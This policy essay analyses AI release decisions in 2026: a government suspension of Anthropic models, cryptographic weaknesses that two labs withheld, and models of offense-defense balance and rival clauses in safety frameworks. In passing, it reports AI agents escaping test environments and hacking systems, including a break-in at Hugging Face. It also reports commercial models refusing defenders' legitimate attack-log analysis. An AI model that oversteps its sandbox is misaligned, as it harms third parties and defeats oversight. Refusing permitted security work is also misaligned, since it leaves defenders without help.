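On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls.

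The order has most features of a spoiler case. Anthropic and its outside testers had judged the release safe enough, but a single, more pessimistic actor could block it. The block took a useful product away from users, while other public models still had the ability that had caused the alarm.

However, nearly all the evidence that the order was a mistake comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales. Anthropic does say that the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may also have wanted to put pressure on Anthropic. The two had recently clashed over military uses of Claude, and the Stimson Center notes that this raised suspicions of a political motive. If pressure was the aim, officials did not misjudge the danger, so the spoiler model does not describe what they did.

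A government veto is also one of the few things that can stop the most optimistic developer, at least within that government's reach. Suppose a developer and a government judge each release independently, with the same spread of errors as in the original model, and both must approve it. A release worth −1 then goes ahead 2.5% of the time, compared with 16% if the developer decides alone. But a release worth +1 fails 29% of the time instead of 16%. The government's veto prevents about as many bad releases as it blocks good ones, so it is worth having if a bad release does more harm than the loss of a good one. The veto also does less harm if the government can quickly correct a mistaken refusal, as it did here.

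Even a short refusal had side effects. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of American models. Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. None of this would have happened if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 by 18 days on its own.

Anthropic did not object to a government veto in principle. It wanted a law that set out a transparent process based on technical facts, whereas the letter of 12 June contained no explanation of the danger. An executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, and Sam Altman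 said this was not quite the best process.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The first of its four criteria is how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass in the Amazon report would have scored very low on this criterion.

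## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government and kept the details secret.

Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap, and lets a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes the two main kinds in use. RSA dates from 1978 and probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer and more efficient.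 A large enough quantum computer would break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, ran a long public process to choose replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and released the first standards in 2024.

### From private reports to a public statement

The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Rumours spread before any official notice. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) traces much of the early rumour to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

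On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice that day, which Tsai reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" and urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day.

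The two notices were hard to reconcile. To reconcile them, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that an attack might already be possible, but so expensive that few organisations could afford to run it.

Many people also confused the warning with a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had published two days earlier. Bellovin wrote that this attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) nevertheless presented the NSA's warning as a response to the attack. Readers who believed that had reason to distrust the standards the NSA was recommending.

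Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up the confusion on 3 December by telling journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned other algorithms now in use, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse's confirmation is some evidence that the discovery is valid, but outsiders cannot check the agency's judgment because he did not say how the agency reached it.

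Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then published their joint statement, which left the public with these answers:

| Question | Public answer on 5 December |
|---|---|
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the mathematics of some cryptography now in use |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld |
| How would an attack work? | Withheld |
| When did each company find them? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |
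| Did both companies find the same ones? | Not stated |
| Do they affect the post-quantum standards? | No |
| Do they threaten the public? | Not immediately |
| What should organisations do? | Move to the post-quantum standards sooner |

### What a second discovery implies

If only one company had found the weaknesses, it might have been lucky or unusually skilled. A second discovery makes that less likely. Suppose a weakness is at first equally likely to be easy or hard to find, and any company with a strong enough model has a 50% chance of finding an easy one and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. After one company finds the weakness, the odds are ten to one that it is easy to find. After a second company finds it independently, they are a hundred to one. Even if a third had searched and found nothing, the odds would be about fifty to one.

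If the weakness is easy to find and four more laboratories acquire strong enough models, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will find it. The companies seem to expect something similar, since they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

This reasoning depends on facts that the companies have not disclosed. If they found different weaknesses, each weakness has only one known discoverer, although the two discoveries would still show that models of this strength can find such weaknesses. The discoveries may also have been less independent than "separately" implies, because the two companies train similar models and read the same mathematics. A rumour that one had succeeded could have encouraged the other to look, and outsiders cannot rule this out without dates.

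The announcements have probably also shortened the time the weaknesses will stay secret. A mathematician who knows that a weakness exists will search longer than one who suspects there is nothing to find. As with bird flu, everybody could learn from the public warning where experts had seen danger.

### When the repair takes years

Security researchers customarily handle dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, often about 90 days, and then publishes. The deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report, and publication lets others check the finding and learn from it. Anthropic had followed much the same practice with the software flaws it found through Project Glasswing.

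No single maker can repair a weakness in mathematics, because the same algorithm may be in browsers, bank systems, military radios and the chips that check a device's software. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) shows how slowly such things change with the example of DNSSEC, which guards against forged internet addresses. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. Some equipment can't change its algorithms unless somebody replaces the circuit board.

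A partial repair may also protect very little. If an attacker can forge signatures under an old algorithm, every computer that still accepts the old signatures remains exposed, even if it also accepts new ones. An adversary can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once an attack becomes practical, and no later repair will protect those recordings.

At least the replacement already exists, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The remaining work has very different deadlines:

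| Organisation | Target for finishing the move |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Secrecy is therefore most useful to those who can move fastest. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone else finds the weaknesses and publishes or exploits them. The secret then has an 84% chance of lasting until Anthropic and OpenAI finish in mid-2027, but only a 24% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. A hospital with old equipment may need even longer.

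Anthropic and OpenAI have also set no date for publishing their methods. Secrecy about an ordinary software flaw can end once it is repaired. In this case, some systems may never move off the weak cryptography, so someone will have to decide how few unprotected systems must remain before the methods can be published.

### The case for withholding

Defenders can act on this warning without knowing how the attack works, because moving to the new standards protects them from the weaknesses. Publishing the method now would help attackers immediately, while most defenders could do little more with it than they are already doing. That is a stronger argument for secrecy than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, when researchers wanted the model itself so they could study how to detect its output.

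In their statement, the companies also defended looking for such weaknesses. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, maintains that attempts to break cryptography strengthen it. These arguments make a better case for doing the research than for keeping its results secret. If adversaries will soon make the same discoveries, secrecy gains less time. Cryptographers also come to trust a system because it has survived attacks they know about, and they cannot know about attacks that are kept private.

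### The case against

Privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian made the fullest case against the secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), written the day before the joint statement. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret and would lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. Academic cryptographers outside that circle had little to say. NIST's short statement named no algorithms, and the public was relying on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

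Without the facts, well-informed people gave conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he told people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Valsorda concluded from the NSA's advisory that the problem affected elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. He recommended RSA with longer keys as a stopgap for anyone who could not yet adopt the new standards. An engineer who followed Valsorda's advice might have moved a system to an algorithm that Prince considered suspect.

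Valsorda had noticed that the NSA told operators to look for the 256-bit curves but not for RSA. Ryan Hurst, an engineer who has worked on such migrations, was less confident about what the list implied. He would have expected the same list without any new attack, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred RSA and a larger curve. Bellovin leaned towards Valsorda's reading but called the evidence "tea leaves".

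The companies have a much better case for withholding the method than the names of the algorithms. Engineers need the names to decide what to replace first. The names would also help attackers choose where to search, but attackers can already get some of that help from Valsorda's analysis.

The vagueness also caused harm outside engineering. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and its holders could not find out whether the weaknesses affected them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in security companies soared. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people, and an American official assured the public that "Bank accounts are not being drained," but the statement still did not mention bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% and then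 fell back the same afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Soghoian feared that panic would also lead organisations to rush their upgrades and break important systems. He compared this to the Y2K work, but without the years of planning and testing. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, was urging calm for a similar reason, and thought people were reading too much into the notices. The companies could have withheld the method without this confusion if they had said on 2 December, as they did three days later, that the discoveries were their own and unrelated to Anthropic's published work.

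The Rupture Brief also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. British officials and Cloudflare also know at least something about the weaknesses, but the companies' statement mentions consulting only the US government. That government has a conflict of interest, because the NSA has to protect American communications but can also use an undisclosed weakness to read other people's.

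Soghoian asked whether the NSA had known of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it had, partly because the agency left 256-bit curves off a list of approved algorithms in 2015. Nobody has produced direct evidence for this. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is slight evidence against it, though the NSA might not have told an ally. If Wang is right, at least three parties discovered the weaknesses, and the public lost years in which it could have moved to safer algorithms without rushing.

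### Restraint so far

Nobody has published an attack, so the least cautious capable actor has not yet decided the outcome. But the two companies' restraint does not really provide two independent tests of the prediction, because both consulted the same government about what to disclose. *Nature* and *Science* were in a similar position in the bird flu dispute, when officials drew both journals into one process. The real test will come when somebody outside this arrangement finds the weaknesses. If a hostile intelligence service finds them, it will probably use them quietly, and the public may not find out for years. The unilateralist's curse doesn't cover that danger, because such a service does not share the companies' aims.

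The companies may already have lost control of a smaller secret. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken, in cryptographers' specialised sense of the word. If the source was right, the source and Schneier revealed what two companies and at least two governments had declined to say.

It is too early to judge whether withholding the weaknesses was better than publishing them. That depends on how many resources the attack requires, how soon others find it and how many systems switch to different cryptography before then. Even a few years without an attack wouldn't settle the question, since the attack might have required too many resources for anyone to try.

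The companies did roughly what the principle of conformity advises, since each consulted others before deciding what to reveal. Nothing they have published suggests that the argument itself influenced them, and private reporting was already the custom in computer security. Anthropic's record suggests that it decides what to publish according to how dangerous the finding is. It published its attack on the post-quantum standards. Earlier in 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, it had also announced theoretical weaknesses in two other algorithms, which threatened no system in use. It withheld only the discovery that affects systems people rely on now. But withholding it cost Anthropic little, because unlike a developer that withholds a model, Anthropic gave up no product it could have sold.

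## What one developer's restraint achieves when others can release

When several developers can release the same thing, one developer's restraint usually only delays its release. For GPT-2, the delay was about four to seven months. The unilateralist's curse explains why such delays end, but whether they are worth having depends on who has to wait and what everyone does in the meantime.

### When publication helps attackers more

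In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing research increases deliberate misuse and when it reduces it. They left out the other benefits of open science, so research that increases misuse could still be worth publishing.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it another way. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps very capable people who had nearly found it themselves, while a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

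Defenders also gain only from knowledge that they lacked and can use, but they need a remedy as well, one they can install widely at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet this condition, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks do not meet it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Research on enriching uranium is an extreme case, since a centrifuge design does not help defenders build shelters.

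Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can imitate people. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update will stop employees from trusting a voice they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

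The factors they listed have held up better than this generalisation. Their reasoning favours disclosure most for software flaws, and many of the sharpest disputes of 2026 were about models that find and exploit such flaws. Yet by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. There were too few people to make repairs, which is another factor on the list. The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December are more like the master keys, because a remedy exists but will take years to install.

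Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ignore the common excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five laboratories each publish because they expect another to, all five publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

A developer with no influence over its rivals will find the advice harder to accept. If a competitor will publish next month regardless, withholding delays release by one month, and a rule for the whole field doesn't lengthen that delay. The rule suited the researchers of 2019 fairly well, because Hugging Face and AI21 held back out of respect for OpenAI, but it suits companies in rival countries less well.

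### Measuring risk against what already exists

Judging a release by its marginal risk leads to the opposite conclusion about the same excuse, because marginal risk counts only the harm that the release adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for this measure, according to Commey, and identified easy customisation and weak monitoring as the features of open models that produce both their benefits and their harms.

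The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the measure when the White House asked it whether to restrict open models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- Models with open weights pose more of it than closed models do.
- Large models pose more of it than small models or other technologies, such as search engines.
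- Future open models would add to the risk from those already public.

The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, partly by measuring how far open models trail closed ones, and to restrict access if the risks grew. But it recognized that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

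The first half of the advice has fared well. American and British testers now measure the lag, and they examined Kimi K3 before its weights were released. The idea of marginal risk has also spread, for example to the severity scale for safeguard bypasses that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. The second half has fared worse. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025. Most of the largest open releases of 2026 came from Chinese companies, and an American restriction on publishing would not apply to them.

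The measure also has a weakness, because a developer who looks only at the margin can easily forget that small additions accumulate. If each new open model adds a tenth to what attackers could already do, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers can do 2.6 times as much as they could at the start. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

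### Whom withholding delays

In a study of when to publish dangerous models, Commey considers attackers and defenders separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, train a copy on its output, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Casual misusers use whatever is easily available. Defenders range from large security teams to volunteers who maintain free software, and many of them lack both the money and the legal freedom to do what an intelligence agency does.

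Suppose that an actor finds substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that actor, then releasing it at the start adds, on average,

q·e^(−λt)

to what the actor can do at time t. Commey's baseline gives these results after one year:

| Actor | λ | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute | What release adds |
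|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50q |
| Casual misusers | about 0 | very long | almost none | nearly q |

Withholding the model therefore sets defenders back more than it does the most dangerous adversaries, if the model is equally useful to both. It mainly keeps the model from casual misusers. Commey, however, assumes that the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, with a q of 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. Release then adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, which nearly closes the gap between them.

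These rates are assumptions, and different rates can reverse the result. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82q for adversaries and 0.22q for defenders. Even when defenders gain more, release may be a mistake, because a unit of capability may do more damage in attack than it prevents in defence.

The figure for casual misusers seems too high for 2026. If open models keep trailing closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, casual misusers will be able to download equivalents of most withheld models well within a year, though they may not be able to run the largest. Withholding a model would then protect the public from these misusers for those months, but make little difference after a year.

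A developer's restraint delays release less when there are more rivals. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add up, so if one rival would take two years on average to publish an equivalent, the first of four such rivals would publish one in six months on average. The unilateralist's curse also grows stronger as more developers become able to release, so a developer's restraint is worth least when the curse is strongest.

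Commey counts publication by rivals as a route to a substitute, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe would leave it out. Both can be right, because they answer different questions. A developer that wants to know how much time it will gain by holding back has to count its rivals. But if it is choosing a rule it hopes others will follow, counting them means assuming the rule will fail.

An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can delay a defender. After an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the company's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its unreleased research models, which it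 had been testing with reduced safeguards.

The intruder therefore had fewer restrictions than the people investigating it. But this single case doesn't show how often defenders meet such refusals, and the obstacle was the safeguards on models already on sale, not a decision to withhold one. Hugging Face recommended that security teams keep a vetted model of their own for work that hosted models refuse. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

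### A head start for defenders

Giving a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, looks like a way to get the benefits of access without the misuse. Commey's condition for success is strict. The defenders must have working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

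μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries when they have unlimited time, and the second is smaller the sooner the public release comes.

In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A two-week head start, the length Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, would succeed 9% of the time. Six months would succeed 60% of the time, and an unlimited head start 72%. In one of Commey's less favourable examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely raises that figure.

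The repairs that followed Project Glasswing suggest that volunteers are closer to the unfavourable example than to the baseline. Maintainers were fixing about 100 flaws a month, with nearly 4,500 outstanding, a repair rate of about 0.27 a year. Against adversaries at the baseline rate, even an unlimited head start would protect against only 22% of the flaws. The true share is probably higher, because the real backlog is smaller than the count. Doubling the pace of repairs would raise the 22% limit to 36%, which no extension of the delay could do. Paying maintainers may therefore be more useful than a longer delay.

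Commey then compares four ways to release a model, adding up the benefits and harms over time. He repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | When it does best | Baseline score | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Casual misuse is severe and adversaries find substitutes slowly | −1.46 | 18% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | Casual misuse is high, but wide access helps defence a great deal | −1.07 | 31% |
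| Open weights with safeguards | Casual misuse is moderate | −1.11 | 44% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | There is very little casual misuse | −1.96 | 7% |

Each policy is the best choice under some conditions because each deals best with a different danger. Controlled access is the only one that allows the developer to withdraw the model. Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because many casual misusers won't bother. In the baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%. If hardly anybody would misuse the model, defenders still lose that benefit, but the safeguards prevent almost no misuse.

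The baseline slightly favours giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, since he allowed no head start longer than two years. The shares in the table also don't show how often each policy is right, because they depend on the ranges he chose for his assumptions. Controlled access won 8% of the combinations when he narrowed those ranges and 32% when he widened them.

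The results depend more on the level of casual misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access is the best option in 3% of the combinations in which casual misuse is lowest and 38% of those in which it is highest. Varying the adversaries' speed moves that share only from 25% to 13%. The number of ordinary criminals waiting for a free tool therefore matters more in this model than what foreign governments will have anyway, which is often the focus of arguments about withholding AI models.

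Nobody has measured that number. Commey lists it as one of six unknowns. The others are how long adversaries take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to find one, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, how much extra defence wide participation produces, and how often safeguards block legitimate security work. The measured lag between open and closed models doesn't settle any of these, because it compares release dates rather than what particular people can do. Without these six values, the model is more useful for exposing weak arguments than for making decisions. A company that claims its restraint gives defenders time should be able to say who those defenders are and when their protections will be ready.

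### Rules that refer to rivals

The largest developers account for rivals in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat and requires safeguards even during development.

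The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause as soon as it appeared.

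Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar allowances. Under its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

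The argument for such clauses is that safeguards are expensive and sometimes achieve nothing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases the company's computing needs by about 20%. With that increase, a budget for six training runs would cover only five. If an equally capable model is already free to download without safeguards, a criminal can use that one instead, and the careful developer has spent money and annoyed its customers for very little benefit.

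The case is much weaker when the rival has some safeguards. Suppose three companies sell models that are equally useful for an attack, and the models block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. If an attacker tries each model once, and the chances of success are independent, he gets through at least one 25% of the time. If the strictest company lowers its blocking rate to 81%, still better than its worst competitor, he gets through 38% of the time. If the company that blocked 95% also drops to 81%, he gets through almost half the time.

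A clause that required a company only to stay ahead of its worst rival would permit both reductions. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should forbid them, so nearly all the protection depends on that condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. The condition also becomes easier to satisfy as standards fall, because each reduction looks smaller compared with the risk that others have already created. If every developer had such a clause and judged its own compliance generously, the least cautious developer would determine how careful all the others were, whereas in the original argument it determines only whether the step happens.

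OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. A lax competitor can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI using the clause or making the announcement that the clause requires.

A better idea in the same OpenAI framework is to judge whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's careless release cannot make the next model look harmless. However, it will eventually treat many things as dangerous that everybody can already do. A company could use the fixed baseline to decide which models need safeguards, and consider current conditions only to decide which safeguards still work.

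Government rules of this kind could also reward the releases they are meant to discourage, because a company can create the rival model itself. A reader of the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter raised this objection to the idea of exempting from a licence anything that the best open-weight model can already do. A company that cared only about profit could publish the weights of its new model and then immediately sell access to it without a licence. It could even train an old, weak model to be good at hacking and publish that instead, which would widen the exemption without giving away anything valuable.

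OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. According to Constantin, OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI was still applying the framework and linking to the April 2025 version, which contains the clause about rivals.

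OpenAI had some excuse to use the clause that summer, because Z.ai had just published the weights of GLM-5.3, a strong hacking model with weak safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its own safeguards instead. This is only mild evidence that the clause is harmless, because Astra was more capable than GLM-5.3 and one of OpenAI's own models had recently escaped from a test.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. Under this framework, OpenAI may deploy a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and the test makes no allowance for what rivals do. A company facing competition may therefore be more likely to keep promises to a regulator than promises to itself, provided the regulator enforces them.

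### Deciding together

A clause about rivals is a poor substitute for an agreement with them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They want common standards under which developers open a model only after showing that it is safe enough. Even companies with written rules do not always show that they follow them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models of early 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

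An agreement can be useful without including everyone. In the original model with five independent actors, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1. If four of them agree to act only when at least three of the four are in favour, the chance falls to 17%, and nearly all of that comes from the actor outside the agreement. This assumes that the outsider is as careful as the others, but a developer that refuses to join probably isn't.

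The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

These powers apply to any company that wants to sell in Europe, wherever it is based. They work less well on open weights, which the Commission cannot recall. The voluntary code that accompanies the law partly accounts for this. According to Özcan and colleagues, its guidance for developers of open models is to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning later users, because nobody can reliably monitor the models afterwards.

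It is also unclear how far the law covers what happens inside a laboratory. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, reports that some lawyers think such tests fall under an exemption for research.

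Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The agreement contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a signatory could release almost any model without violating it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

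Shared alerts could still help with the curse if signatories told one another why they had held a model back, as well as what had gone wrong. But the developers who most need that evidence may not have signed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training. It would also make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

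These rules would apply earlier than Europe's powers over sales because they cover training and internal use. Earlier coverage matters because a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The proposals are not currently binding. If Congress adopted them, they would bind laboratories under US jurisdiction, including unwilling ones, but would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights.

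The wait seems designed for a country that is ahead. American laboratories could wait 60 to 90 days once without losing their lead over open models in hacking, but they could lose it if they had to wait several times a year and foreign laboratories didn't. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different objection. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would find the rules easier to meet than a new competitor would. But it would also have to submit its own training to a veto, and it had already learned from the government's June order how expensive a veto can be.

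OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for the leading laboratories to act collectively, and for governments to change their incentives and help them coordinate. It proposes that governments set security requirements for companies that host models as well as for those that develop them. An American law cannot withdraw Kimi K3, but it could require an American company that rents out access to the model to watch for attacks and cut off the customers responsible. Such a law would restrain many casual misusers, but not a criminal group that rents its own chips or anyone running a model small enough for a laptop.
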